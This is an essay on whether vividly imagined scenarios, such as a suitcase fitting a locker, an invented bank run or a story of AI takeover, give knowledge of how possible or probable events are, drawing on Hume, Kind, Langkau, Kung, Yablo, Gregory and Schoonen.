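# Whether vivid imagined scenarios give knowledge of how likely events are

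## Imagining, possibility and probability

People often judge how likely an event is by imagining it. They picture the event, or follow a scenario (a described or imagined sequence of events leading to an outcome), and come away feeling that it could easily happen or that it hardly could. Philosophers have asked whether such imagining can give knowledge of the world, and psychologists have studied how it affects people's estimates. The question matters for everyday planning, forecasting, and any argument that uses a scenario to persuade people that its outcome deserves their attention.

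The night before a flight, a traveller wonders whether her suitcase will fit in the overhead locker. She has flown with the airline before and pictures the locker. She imagines lifting the case, turning it so that the wheels go in first, and seeing the door close, and she decides that it will fit.

A reader finishes a long, detailed story in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. The story has dates, a company and a frightened engineer, and each event follows naturally from the last. That morning he would have put the chance of this happening at 2 in 100. By evening he would say 10 in 100, though in between he has seen only the story and no measurements, forecasts or news.

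What have the traveller and the reader each learned? The traveller seems to have found out something about a suitcase and a locker without touching either. The philosophers Kinberg and Levy begin *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* with this question about the suitcase. They argue against Timothy Williamson, who holds that the basic function of imagining is to provide a means to knowledge, mostly of mundane matters. They doubt that everyday imagining is reliable enough to count as one. But both sides can at least say what the traveller would know if she knew anything, namely that the suitcase fits in the locker. It is less clear what the reader would know. He might have learned that an AI takeover could happen, that it is likely, or only that it is likelier than he thought. A story could support one of these claims without supporting the other two.

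### Imagining and supposing

To imagine a situation is to represent it in the mind without thereby taking it to be real, often with sensory images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) similarly defines imagining as representing something without trying to capture how things really are, now and from one's own point of view. Someone who has just read that King's College is on fire may picture the flames and also believe they are real. On many accounts, imagining doesn't require images. Neil Van Leeuwen gives the example of a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* who imagines that elves live forever, which nobody could picture because it would take too long.

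To suppose something is to take a proposition as given for the sake of argument, which requires no images or elaboration. For example, someone might suppose that a certain candidate wins the next election and work out what would follow for the economy. The traveller could have approached her problem in the same way, without picturing anything. She could have supposed that the case was 55 centimetres deep and the locker 60, and concluded that the case was not too deep for the locker.

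Philosophers disagree about whether supposing is a minimal form of imagining or a different state of mind. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft take the first view. Others point to differences in content, since suppositions tend to be less detailed, or in effect. Richard Moran, for example, argues that imagining tends to bring feelings and further states of mind with it, while supposing does not. Kinberg and Levy distinguish "suppositional" imagining, which merely considers a proposition, from "immersive" imagining, in which a person tries to live through the scenario in their mind. They regard the first as "plain old hypothetical reasoning", which raises no new questions for a theory of knowledge. One can distinguish supposing from imagining without settling whether they differ in kind or only in degree.

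The difference in effect matters most for the reader. Had he supposed, in the course of some dry argument, that AI systems take control, he would probably have finished the argument with the credence he began with. Instead he lived through it for an evening. People usually keep what they imagine apart from what they believe; Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this quarantining, and her example is the person who imagines winning the lottery and does not expect to find a million dollars in her account. The barrier leaks, though. Someone who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate before opening the door. The reader's move from 2 to 10 in 100 could be a leak of this kind, or he could have noticed something true about the world, and the two may feel the same to him. (Whether the vividness of the images makes a difference here depends on what vividness is, on which theories diverge.)

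### Kinds of possibility

"It could happen" has several meanings, and a scenario may establish one without establishing another. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007) set out the standard meanings in *The Epistemology of Modality*, and the suitcase example can illustrate them all.

A claim is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, so the suitcase cannot be both in the locker and not in it. A claim is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, so the suitcase cannot travel to the locker faster than light. Metaphysical possibility is harder to define. On the traditional account, a claim is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, which is a complete way things might have been. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2017), in *The epistemology of modality*, describe it as possibility in the broadest objective sense. Many philosophers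 think that having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold. If they are right, it is metaphysically impossible for the suitcase to have a gold clasp with atomic number 78, although the description breaks no rule of logic.

On the usual view, whatever is physically possible is also metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is also logically possible, but not the other way round. However, David Chalmers holds that logical and metaphysical possibility coincide, and Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical and physical possibility do. Practical possibility is narrower than physical possibility because it also holds certain circumstances fixed, such as a person's strength or the size of a container. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of Lisa, whose car trunk has room for a beach umbrella and a beach chair together. The traveller's question is also about practical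 possibility, since it takes the space in the aircraft as fixed.

Epistemic possibility, or possibility for all one knows, falls outside the nested kinds of possibility and depends on a person's evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), something is epistemically possible for a person if her evidence, together with flawless reasoning, does not rule it out. Rain and sunshine are both possible for her until she looks out of the window. Similarly, if the traveller has never measured her suitcase, it is possible for her that it fits in the locker and possible that it doesn't. Only one of these is possible for her brother, who has measured both the case and the locker.

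Something can be possible for all one knows but impossible in another sense, or possible in another sense but known to be false. Before anyone had done the chemistry, gold with atomic number 78 was possible for all anyone knew, yet (if the view above is right) it could never have existed. Conversely, Hillary Clinton could have won the 2016 election without violating any law of logic or nature, but her victory is not an open question for anyone who has read about the result.

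The reader of the AI story can establish some of these kinds of possibility very easily. The philosopher Amy Kind, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, mentions talking mirrors, flying broomsticks and a goose that lays golden eggs. All are physically impossible, but all are logically possible on Hume's principle that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. If the story shows only that an AI takeover is logically possible too, the reader has learned almost nothing. He wants to know whether the laws of nature and the circumstances of the coming decades allow it, and whether anything he already knows rules it out.

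### Probability, credence and base rate

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. It can describe the world, as when a coin lands heads about half the time, or a person's degree of belief in a claim, which is called a credence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the degree to which someone believes a claim is a measure of her willingness to act on it to get what she wants. An ideally rational person's credences obey the rules of probability, so her credence in a claim and her credence in its negation sum to 1.

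Because the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, when the reader raised his credence in an AI takeover from 0.02 to 0.10, he also lowered his credence that no takeover will happen from 0.98 to 0.90. The story gave him a lot of material about a takeover, but he would do well to ask what reason it gave him to think the absence of one less likely.

A base rate is the share of cases of some general kind in which an event occurs, before one considers the special features of the case in hand. If 200 passengers have recently taken this model of suitcase on the traveller's route, and 145 of them got it into the locker, the base rate is 145 in 200, or 0.725, which is a good starting point for her estimate. The reader has no such count of civilisations that built powerful AI systems. He could use wider groups, such as earlier technologies that people feared, or earlier occasions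 on which one group took power from another, but these would give him very different numbers, and it is not obvious which group is the right one. Scenarios are attractive partly because, where counts are lacking, a story may be the most definite thing anyone has to offer.

### Two rules

The conjunction rule is the law that two things together are never more probable than either alone. To find the probability of both, one multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first:

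P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Since the second factor is at most 1, the product cannot exceed P(A), and by the same reasoning it cannot exceed P(B). Suppose the airline uses a larger aircraft on 70 per cent of its flights and a smaller one on the rest, and the suitcase fits on 95 per cent of the larger aircraft's flights and 20 per cent of the smaller one's. The probability that the traveller gets the larger aircraft and her case fits is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. That is lower than both the probability that she gets the larger aircraft (0.7) and the probability that her case fits (0.725). The rule is easy to accept in this form, but people often break it when the added details make a good story.

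The law of total probability says how to put the separate ways in which a thing can come about back together:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

On the smaller aircraft the case fits on only 20 per cent of occasions. So the probability that it fits is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is 0.665 + 0.06, or 0.725. (In the count of passengers, 133 of the 140 on larger aircraft succeeded and 12 of the 60 on smaller ones, which makes the 145.)

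The traveller pictured a locker on the larger aircraft because that was the one she remembered. Even if her image was accurate in every detail, it covered only one of the two cases that determine her chance of success. If she bases her confidence on the image, she will put that chance at about 0.95, when it is 0.725. Examining the image more closely will not help her, because it does not include the smaller aircraft.

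The reader is in a worse position. His story combines many specific events, such as a particular company making a particular blunder in a particular year, so the whole sequence is very improbable, as is any detailed account of the future, including the optimistic ones. The takeover itself could still be probable, because its probability is the sum over every route that leads to it, most of which nobody has written down. But the fact that the one written route reads smoothly doesn't show that the sum is large. To work out the takeover's probability from the story's, he would need to know what share of the total this route makes up, and he can't learn that from the story alone.

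### What "possible" leaves open

If an event is possible for all one knows, one should not treat it as certain not to happen, but very little else follows about its probability. An event with a probability of one in a billion is possible, and so is one with a probability of nine in ten, which is 900 million times as probable. A possible event can even have a probability of zero. If a dart with an infinitely fine tip hits a board, it must land on some point, yet on the usual mathematical treatment each single point has probability zero of being hit. Apart from such cases, knowing that an event is possible rules out only a probability of zero.

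The objective kinds of possibility don't imply even that much. Clinton's victory in 2016 is still metaphysically and physically possible, but a well-informed person's credence that it happened is as close to zero as credences get.

Degrees of possibility do not close the gap, because they only rank events by how easily they could have happened, and every event in such a ranking could be rare. Mallozzi and colleagues include among their examples the claim that Italy could more easily have been in the 2018 World Cup final than America. That may be true, but neither team was in the final, and the comparison does not give a probability for either outcome. It only orders the two by how much would have had to be different.

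### Three claims that a scenario might support

"This could happen" is a claim about possibility, and it is the easiest of the three to support by example. One coherent account of how the event could come about is enough if each step is possible, though a reader may miss an inconsistency or an impossible step. The claim doesn't require a record of past cases, but a single past case would show that events of that kind can happen.

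To say that an event is likely is to make a claim about how confident one should be that it will happen. A single route to the event, however convincing, cannot establish that claim unless there is reason to think that this route is highly probable by itself. Otherwise, one has to weigh all the routes to the event against all the routes that lead elsewhere. The traveller could make this claim only after doing her sum.

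"This is likelier than I thought" compares a new credence with an old one, so it can be true of an event that remains very unlikely. A person whose credence rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, should still expect the event not to happen. The claim can also be false of a likely event. Someone who put the chance of rain at 0.9 before reading a vivid description of a downpour, and still does afterward, has learned nothing from it about how likely rain is.

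Whether the reader is entitled to the third claim depends on how he arrived at his 2 in 100. If he assumed that AI systems had no way to gain control, and the story showed him one that he cannot fault, then his old number rested on a mistake and he has a reason to raise it. Kinberg and Levy, despite their doubts, suggest that imagination can help in a similar way, by mapping out possibilities, and that people who suspect they have missed some should be less confident in their view. But if the 2 in 100 already included a fair allowance for routes of this kind, the story has only filled in one of them. The same reasoning can also correct a credence downward. If the traveller imagines boarding the smaller aircraft, her confidence should fall from 0.95 towards 0.725.

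New evidence is the usual reason for changing a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of the eclipse of 29 May 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed an effect that Einstein had predicted. Physicists were surprised and became more confident in Einstein's theory. The observation could have contradicted the theory, whereas the reader's story ended as its author chose, so its ending is not evidence in the way that the observation was.

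## What vividness can and cannot show about an imagined scene

The reader of the AI story might reply that he had more evidence than its ending, because he also pictured the frightened engineer clearly. In ordinary life, a clear view of something is better evidence than a dim one, and he might think the same is true of imagined scenes. Whether he is right depends on what makes an imagined scene vivid, a question that goes back at least to David Hume.

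### Hume's vivacity

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as what a person sees and hears, and ideas, which are copies of impressions. He held that the two resemble each other in everything except "their degree of force and vivacity". In Hume's account, a memory keeps much of the vivacity of the impression it copies, while an idea of the imagination loses it and is faint and hard to hold steady.

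Hume later added that an idea a person assents to feels different from one she merely imagines, and he described this difference, too, as one of force or vivacity. So on his account belief depends partly on how an idea feels, and a story that made an idea forceful enough would bring its reader some way towards believing it. This may be what happened to the reader that evening, but the force of the idea gives him no reason to think that the belief is true.

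Few philosophers now think that vividness distinguishes perceiving, remembering and imagining. People sometimes confuse what they imagined with what they remember, and some imaginings are more vivid than some memories. Experiments that Perky published in 1910 suggest that people can even mistake something they are seeing for something they are imagining. If people cannot reliably tell from vividness whether they are seeing a thing or imagining it, they probably cannot tell from vividness how often it happens.

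Hume may also have had more than one feature in mind. Trudy Govier separates his words for an idea's staying power, such as "strong", "steady" and "firm", from his words for its clarity or amount of detail, such as "vivid", "lively" and "intense". An advertising jingle, for example, can have a lot of staying power but little detail.

### Why vividness resists definition

Psychologists started to measure vividness before anyone had defined it. In 1880 Francis Galton asked 100 men, and later 172 schoolboys, to picture that morning's breakfast table and report how bright, well defined and naturally coloured the image was. David Marks's 1973 questionnaire, still widely used, has 16 questions about imagined people and scenes. Respondents answer on a five-point scale from an image "as vivid as normal vision" to no image at all.

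Researchers have looked for correlations between these scores and performance on other tasks, such as recalling visual details, and some think the correlations vindicate the questionnaire. Kind replies in *Imaginative Vividness* that the correlations show at most that the questionnaire measures something. The scale uses the word "vivid", so what it measures depends on how each respondent understands the word, and we have no special reason to believe they all understand it the same way.

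Kind therefore tries to define vividness. She asks what makes one engaged imagining more vivid than another, setting aside the use of "vivid imagining" to mean engaged imagining as opposed to supposing. A good definition would use a coherent notion that applies to both seeing and imagining. It would also pick out a felt difference between the two, and one that people mean when they call an image vivid. She tests several candidates against these requirements.

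The obvious way to explain vividness is as clarity, but Kind cannot find a meaning of "clear" for mental images that corresponds to its plain meaning for eyesight and photographs. When she wakes up, her bedside clock looks blurred, and a few moments later it looks clear. When her husband is away and she imagines his face, the image is less clear than the sight of him would be, but it isn't blurred like the clock or like a photograph that needs sharpening.

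Detail at first seems to be a better account of vividness. It differs from clarity, since a slightly blurred photograph of a dog may contain a lot of detail and a child's crisp line drawing very little. In Daniel Dennett's example, many people who imagine a tiger cannot say how many stripes it has, because their image leaves the number open, whereas a real tiger has a definite number and usually looks as if it does. Imagining and seeing do differ in this way, but Kind denies that this is what people mean by vividness. A black panther has no stripes to count, so an image of one may be more complete than an image of a tiger, yet someone may imagine the tiger more vividly. An image of a blank white wall that fills the whole view may leave nothing out and still seem less vivid than the wall itself.

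Brightness does not explain vividness, because a person can imagine the same room in dim light and in full light, and the second imagining need not be more vivid. Colour intensity does not explain it either. Kind can imagine the shower scene in *Psycho*, which Alfred Hitchcock filmed in black and white, going differently, with the victim ducking the knife and trying to run. The imagining is vivid but has no colour.

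A photographer can make a picture more vivid by adjusting several settings at once, and vividness in imagination might likewise be a combination of these features. Anyone who defines it this way has to say which features count, how much of each is enough, and how far one can make up for another. Kind thinks the notion of vividness has too little content for anyone to do this, and she calls it "philosophically untenable".

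Her counterexamples rest on introspection, and other people's introspection differs. The philosopher Julia Langkau reports that trying to look at a clock in her imagination is a lot like looking at one without her glasses. But even if some of the counterexamples fail, anyone who treats vividness as a sign of probability would still need to explain why more vivid scenes are likelier to come true, and they can't do that until they can say what vividness is.

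### Sharp images and intense experiences

Langkau agrees with Kind that no single notion of vividness is enough, but she thinks that two are. A mental image is vivid if it accurately imitates perception in at least one respect, such as clarity, detail, brightness or colour. An imaginative experience is vivid if it is intense, meaning that it involves strong emotions and bodily feelings. These two notions easily explain most of the puzzling cases. The image of the *Psycho* scene lacks accuracy in colour, but the experience is intense because the scene is frightening. The tiger with uncounted stripes can be more vivid than the panther because it is more exciting to imagine.

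For evidence that the two differ, she builds on work by Elspeth Jajdelska and colleagues, who studied how written descriptions in literature lead readers to imagine faces. They argue that readers respond emotionally and bodily from the start, and to the face as a whole, rather than first assembling it from accurate information about the eyes, nose and mouth and then responding as they would to a real face. They predict that an author will do better by describing a face's character, movements and outline than by listing its parts. Readers have no trouble imagining the man to whom Henry James gives an "ugly, sickly, witty, charming face" in *The Portrait of a Lady*, although a police artist could do little with that description.

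Langkau extends the idea to landscapes. She first asks readers to imagine a winter walk from a plain description of fresh snow on trees and rocks, mountains behind, and some sun through the clouds. She then gives them a passage from Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* that describes the snow on the boughs as thick pillows and the buried rocks as crouching gnomes. She expects most readers to find Mann's version more vivid. Yet hardly anyone sees gnomes on a winter walk, and Langkau says she is usually trying to keep the snow out of her boots. Mann's imagery makes the imagined experience more intense but less like a real walk.

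This is weak evidence about readers in general. It compares only two passages, one much longer than the other and by a great novelist, and it relies on each reader's own impression. But Langkau needs only one convincing case to show that intensity and resemblance don't always go together, and the gnome example is convincing.

Intensity is therefore a bad guide to probability, since an author can increase it by adding things that nobody would ever see. Accuracy, as Langkau uses the term, requires an image to match an experience, but the image need not match anything in the world. She considers the objection that people can have vivid images of unicorns, although there are no unicorns for the images to match. She answers that such an image is accurate to the extent that it resembles what a person would experience if she saw a unicorn in ideal conditions. So the reader's image of the engineer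 could be perfectly accurate in this sense even if no such engineer will ever exist.

### Pictured and assigned content

Even the sharpest mental image contains only part of what a person imagines. The philosopher Peter Kung asks his readers to imagine the Philadelphia Eagles defeating the Pittsburgh Steelers to win their first Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The image shows a green field and a brown, oblong ball. Kung calls this pictured content "qualitative". The image does not show that the day is Sunday or that the game is the Super Bowl. The imaginer stipulates these things, which Kung calls assigned content. Someone could use the same image to imagine a practice match on a Tuesday by stipulating different things. Christopher Peacocke similarly holds that the same image can be used to imagine a suitcase or a suitcase with a hyena hidden inside it.

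Kung distinguishes the two kinds of content because he thinks they differ in what they can support. According to *Kung's Modal Epistemology* (2021), a short summary of his view, pictured content can support the claim that something is possible because the image shows one consistent way of filling three-dimensional space, though whether it succeeds is disputed. Assigned content cannot support such a claim by itself, because a person can stipulate anything she cannot rule out with certainty as necessarily false, including many things that are in fact impossible. For example, someone can picture a yellow lump on a table and stipulate that it is gold with atomic number 78. The image contains the lump but not its atomic number, so forming it does not show her anything about gold.

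Kung allows assigned content to count when it has independent support. The imaginer may know that the assigned part is actually true, or she may be able to picture it without relying on further unsupported stipulations. For instance, a fan who imagines the Super Bowl knows, from her knowledge of football, that the Eagles and the Steelers both exist and play each other.

Kung's argument concerns metaphysical possibility, but it applies more strongly to probability. If stipulating that something happens does not show that it could happen, it does not show that it happens often. Pictured content does not help much either, because an image shows one occasion and leaves out the others. The traveller's image of the larger aircraft, for example, left out the smaller one.

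### A bank run, sentence by sentence

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, describes an invented bank run. The other two columns classify what each sentence contributes.

| Scenario | Pictured | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet Thursday morning, forty people are queuing outside a savings bank. | A queue, wet pavement, a door | That it is Thursday; that there are forty of them |
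| They have come because of a rumour that the bank lost its money on property loans. | Nothing | The rumour; that it brought them here |
| The rumour is false. | Nothing | All of it |
| A man in a grey raincoat reaches the counter and withdraws £9,000 in fifties. | The raincoat, the counter, banknotes changing hands | The sum; that the money is his |
| He doesn't need it, but he is afraid that the others will empty the bank before he can. | A tense face, perhaps | His motive |
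| At noon the manager tapes a notice to the door and locks it. | The notice, a hand, a key turning | That she is the manager; why she is closing |
| The bank owns enough to repay everyone but cannot sell it in time. | Nothing | All of it |
| Banks of this size fail in this way every few years. | Nothing | The frequency |

Even in the more visual sentences, most of the numbers are assigned rather than counted in the image. An imagined queue usually has no definite number of people, just as an imagined tiger usually has no definite number of stripes, and few people who picture the withdrawal will picture 180 separate banknotes.

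Suppose someone keeps all the images but changes what they represent. The people are queuing for a commemorative coin, the man is withdrawing money to buy a used car, and the manager is closing early because a pipe has burst in the basement. A reader who sharpens the picture until he can see the rain running off the coat gains no more reason to believe in the bank run than in the burst pipe.

Yet the likelihood of a bank run depends almost entirely on the factors in the right-hand column, rather than on pictured details such as the coats and the door. Those factors are how often false rumours start, how many depositors believe them, whether people withdraw money they don't need because they fear that others will, and how quickly a bank can sell what it owns.

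Some imagined scenes arguably show one thing causing another, as when a key turns and the bolt slides across. In a scenario about a factory accident, a forklift might reverse into a rack, tipping it so that a drum falls off. But the image would not show why the driver reversed, why nobody had bolted the rack to the floor, or how often racks fall in factories like this one.

The assigned parts of the bank scenario may all be true, and a reader can check some of them. Depositors queued outside Northern Rock, a British bank, in September 2007, so the reader has good reason to accept that frightened depositors queue. To check the scenario's last sentence, he could count bank failures. Someone with that count could judge how often banks fail just as well without ever having pictured the queue.

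### What an accurate image can settle

A vivid image, in the sense of an accurate one, can be very useful for answering questions about the things it represents. Fabian Dorsch describes a person who is moving house and stands in a rental van, wondering how many of her book boxes will fit in a row across the back. She remembers the size and shape of the boxes, visualises them in the van, and imagines turning them. She finds that four will fit if two stand upright.

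Langkau points out that the image has to be accurate in the right way. The woman in the van could imagine her boxes in black and white without any loss. Someone at an auction who wonders whether a painting will match her curtains needs to imagine the colours accurately but can ignore the details. The image may also help her where a description could not, because she may remember the shade of the curtains well but have no words for it.

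An imagined experience can help in a similar way if it resembles the real one. Cattle often panicked as they approached or left the dip vat, a pool they have to pass through fully immersed. Temple Grandin, who designs livestock equipment, imagined the passage from the cow's point of view, worked out what was frightening the animals, and designed a vat that they entered and left calmly. Similarly, a reader of the bank scenario could imagine himself in the queue and notice that he, too, would want to withdraw his savings. That would be some evidence for the motive of the man in the raincoat, though it comes from one person who has no money at stake.

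In all these cases, the image is only as accurate as the information it is based on. If the traveller remembers the overhead locker as 60 centimetres deep when it is 50, she will imagine her 55-centimetre suitcase fitting easily, and imagining it more vividly will not correct the mistake.

### The beliefs behind the image

If the information matters so much, what does the imagining add to it? Myers argues in *Imaginative Beliefs* that some imaginings are themselves beliefs. He separates the format of a mental state from the attitude it involves. A photograph and a sentence can carry information about the same scene in different formats. Likewise, he says, a person can hold a belief in the format of an image when she imagines realistically, with the aim of getting something right.

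Myers gives the example of Madelyn, who has made too much butternut squash soup and needs a container for the leftovers. She imagines pouring the soup into a large one, sees it fit comfortably, and picks that container up. Myers points out that her imagining does what beliefs do. It responds to evidence, since she would have imagined more soup if she had looked into the pot from another angle and noticed more. She can also draw conclusions from it, and it leads her to pick up the container.

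Many philosophers object that people can choose what they imagine but not what they believe. Myers answers that Madelyn can choose to imagine the soup overflowing, but she cannot choose to have that image respond to her evidence and guide what she does. Myers counts an image as a belief only if it does both.

He then changes the case so that Madelyn's imagining comes from wishful thinking about how much soup she can get into the container. She may see just what she saw before, but now she has no justification for concluding that the soup will fit. Myers infers that a realistic imagining is only as good as the evidence behind it. The sharpness of the image doesn't matter, since Madelyn could easily have a sharper image in the wishful case than in the first and would still need to check whether the soup fits.

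In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) goes further and claims that all imagining consists entirely of using more basic states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He borrows Fred Dretske's requirement that understanding what something is takes a recipe for it that does not include the thing itself, just as a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient. He objects that most theories of imagination compare it to belief or perception but still leave it as a separate ingredient, while his own recipes use only the more basic states.

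Langland-Hassan thinks an image needs a non-imagistic thought to settle what it is about. Myers thinks an image can be about a particular thing because of its causal history, as a photograph is of Niagara Falls because of where someone took it. If he is right, a depositor's image of her own bank may not need a label, and the assigned column of the table becomes a little shorter, though it still includes the motives and the frequency.

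Other philosophers reject the idea that imaginings can be beliefs. Dorsch holds that an imagining can support a conclusion only if the person also believes that the imagining is accurate. Shannon Spaulding holds that the person needs prior knowledge of the subject. Myers objects to Dorsch's view because small children and some animals use images to solve problems without thinking about how accurate the images are. He objects to Spaulding's view, as he reads it, because Madelyn did not already know whether the soup would fit. Their disagreement matters little for judging scenarios, because they all think the support for a conclusion comes from what the person knows or has reason to believe, not from the sharpness of the image.

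Madelyn may still have learned something by imagining. She had seen the soup, remembered the container, and knew roughly how liquids fill things, but she did not know what to conclude until she put these together. By imagining, a person can draw a new conclusion from old beliefs, and the conclusion can be as well supported as those beliefs are.

The reader of the AI story isn't drawing on his own beliefs in the same way as Madelyn, whose image would have changed if her evidence had. His image of the engineer depends on what the author wrote, and the author was guided by beliefs about companies, engineers and AI systems and by the wish to tell a good story. If the author knows a great deal about these subjects, the reader may learn something from the story, as he would from any well-informed person. But however clearly he pictures the engineer's face, he should still ask how the author knows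 that companies make blunders of this kind, and how often they make them.

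## From imagining an event to knowing that it is possible

Imagining an event might show that it could happen, even if it is little evidence of what will happen. Hume thought it did, and in the *Treatise* he cites as an established maxim that whatever the mind clearly conceives could exist. His examples are a golden mountain, which could exist because we can form the idea of it, and a mountain without a valley, which we regard as impossible because we cannot.

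The maxim is too strong as it stands, because people misjudge what they have conceived. Someone who knows no chemistry may think she clearly conceives of gold with atomic number 78. Later philosophers have therefore asked how much of the maxim they can keep.

### Imagining a world that would make a claim true

Stephen Yablo gave an influential weaker version in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). On his definition, a person can conceive a claim if she can imagine a world in which she believes the claim would be true. When she imagines such a world, the claim appears possible to her, much as rain appears to be falling when she looks out of the window. This appearance supports the conclusion that the claim is possible, unless something else she knows counts against it.

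Yablo's definition of conceiving requires more than imagining a scene in which people accept a proposition as true. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved or refuted it when Yablo wrote. A person can imagine mathematicians giving someone a prize for proving it. But the same ceremony could take place if the proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, so the ceremony does not verify the conjecture. Yablo therefore denied that he could conceive the conjecture as true, or as false, in the sense he had defined.

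Peter van Inwagen, in *Modal Epistemology* (1998), used the same requirement to argue that we know much less about possibility than philosophers tend to suppose. He accepted that a table could have stood somewhere else in the room, but doubted that we can know whether there could be transparent iron. To imagine a world that verifies the claim that there could be, one would have to imagine how the atoms are arranged and why light passes through them, in about as much detail as a physicist would need. Imagining a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize and holding up a clear lump that everyone calls iron is not enough. Van Inwagen compared our sense of possibility to judging distances by eye, which works well across a room but fails for the stars.

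Dohrn (2019), in *Modal epistemology made concrete*, responds to van Inwagen's challenge by defending conceiving as evidence of possibility. He holds that a person has reason to think a claim possible if she represents, consistently and in suitably concrete terms, a world that she takes to verify it. He also warns that doubt about such evidence threatens an established practice, since philosophers often have nothing better to offer for their more daring claims. But an established practice can still be unreliable. By requiring concreteness, Dohrn also accepts that a sketchy imagining may not be enough.

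The reader of the AI story should apply the same requirement. If he imagines the engineer staring in horror at her screen, he has imagined someone reacting to a takeover, which is like imagining the prize ceremony. To verify the claim that AI systems could take control, his imagined world would have to include how the systems got money, machines or willing helpers, and why nobody could undo what they did. A story that includes these details gives him more reason to think a takeover is possible than one that describes the engineer more vividly.

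### From reliable eyesight to possible scenes

Many imagined scenes are much more ordinary than transparent iron, and Gregory argues in *Imagery and Possibility* that we are right to trust them. He has never seen a cabbage the size of a car, but he believes that there could be one because he can visualise it. Someone moving a large potted plant up the stairs and through an awkward doorway may visualise several routes and then follow one, presuming that the plant could take the route she pictured.

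Gregory's argument starts from eyesight. In normal light, with undamaged retinas and a drug-free brain, things tend to be the way they look. So if we learn only that someone had a visual experience in such conditions, we may presume that it was accurate. Similarly, we may presume that a swan somebody found in Pontefract was white, because swans in England tend to be white.

A mental image of a pink horse shows things as looking a certain way. Gregory calls that look "reliability-compatible" if human eyesight could produce it while working in good conditions. If it could, then there is a possible situation in which things look that way to someone in good conditions, and we may presume that what she seems to see is really there. She seems to see a pink horse, so we have reason to think that pink horses are possible.

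The argument requires us to know that the look of an image is reliability-compatible, meaning that eyesight could produce that look while working well. Gregory thinks we are good at telling whether it is. We distrust our eyes at once when things look blurred, double, dim or foggy, and humans probably developed this sensitivity because acting on bad visual information is dangerous. If an image strikes us as visually unremarkable, we can reasonably suppose that its look is reliability-compatible.

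M. C. Escher's drawings are an obvious difficulty because they show buildings that could not exist. Gregory answers that an image gives us reason to believe something is possible only if we have no reasons against it, and our knowledge of space gives us such reasons in Escher's case. He admits that he cannot name any look that clearly fails his test. If every look passes, the test excludes nothing, and we have to use other knowledge to work out which scenes are impossible.

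This matters more when he extends the argument to physical possibility. He reasons that an appearance that breaks the laws of nature would probably strike us as abnormal. But the warning signs he lists are flaws such as blur and double vision, and a flying pig can look as sharp as a gull. We know from biology and physics, not from inspecting the image, that pigs cannot fly.

Gregory accepts that images support only claims about things that can appear in them, so they may not help with transparent iron. He suggests going further by reasoning that if things could be like *that*, and P would be true in that case, then P could be true. In the bank run example, the image supports the possibility of a queue outside a bank. To conclude that a run on the bank is possible, the imaginer must also know why people would be queuing, and those reasons, the rumour and the fear, belong to what Kung calls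 assigned content.

### Impossible scenes in good company

Kung lets assigned content count as evidence of possibility when it has independent support. Schoonen (2020), in *Tales of Similarity and Imagination*, argues that this condition admits too much. He asks us to imagine Mark Twain playing basketball with Mark Twin, a twin brother he never had, and jumping higher than his brother. Twain could surely have had a twin. Since no such twin exists, we have to support the name with further imagining. We imagine Jane Clemens conceiving twins, giving birth to both, and holding them with her husband John while the couple chooses their names.

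We can also imagine Mark Twain playing basketball with Samuel Clemens and jumping higher than him. This is impossible, because "Mark Twain" was Samuel Clemens's pen name, and a man cannot jump higher than himself. Yet we can support it in the same way, by imagining Jane giving birth to two boys and naming one Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. The images could be identical in both cases.

Schoonen calls this the problem of modally bad company, and he can produce many such pairs. I can imagine having a headache when I don't have one, and I can imagine that Twain behaved just as he did but had no conscious experience. I can imagine having a metal hip, and I can imagine that Twain was a cleverly disguised robot. A theory that rejects the supporting story in the possible cases implies that I don't know that I could have had a headache, but a theory that accepts it gives me the same reason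 to believe that the impossible cases are possible.

A defender could reply that imagination is fallible and that these are some of its errors. Schoonen objects that there are too many such errors, and that theories of this kind were meant to improve on simpler ones by handling these cases correctly.

Alternatively, a defender could look for a difference between the good imaginings and the bad ones. Schoonen considers six proposals. One would disqualify whatever follows from the stipulations alone, but that treats the imaginings about Twain's twin and Clemens alike. Another would disqualify imaginings that contradict something absolutely certain, but hardly anyone is absolutely certain that Twain did not jump higher than Clemens. Disqualifying incoherent imaginings, such as that of an oval in the shape of a maple leaf, or those people are unwilling to engage in would not help either, because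 the thought of Twain jumping higher than Clemens is coherent and nobody is unwilling to imagine it.

Pointing out that Twain actually was Clemens seems more promising, but Twain also actually had no twin, and we still conclude that he could have had one. To treat the two facts differently, we must already know that a person is necessarily himself but not necessarily twinless. The last proposal, which appeals to an intuition that Twain could not have jumped higher than Clemens, depends on the same prior knowledge.

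Some philosophers, following Saul Kripke, would say that when we seemed to imagine Twain and Clemens as two people, we really imagined two men who looked like them and had their names. Schoonen finds this implausible. If you went to the airport to collect a speaker called Quinn, whom you had imagined as a man, and Quinn turned out to be a woman, you would naturally tell her that you had imagined she was a man. If, as philosophers commonly hold, she could not have been a man, then you imagined something impossible about Quinn herself.

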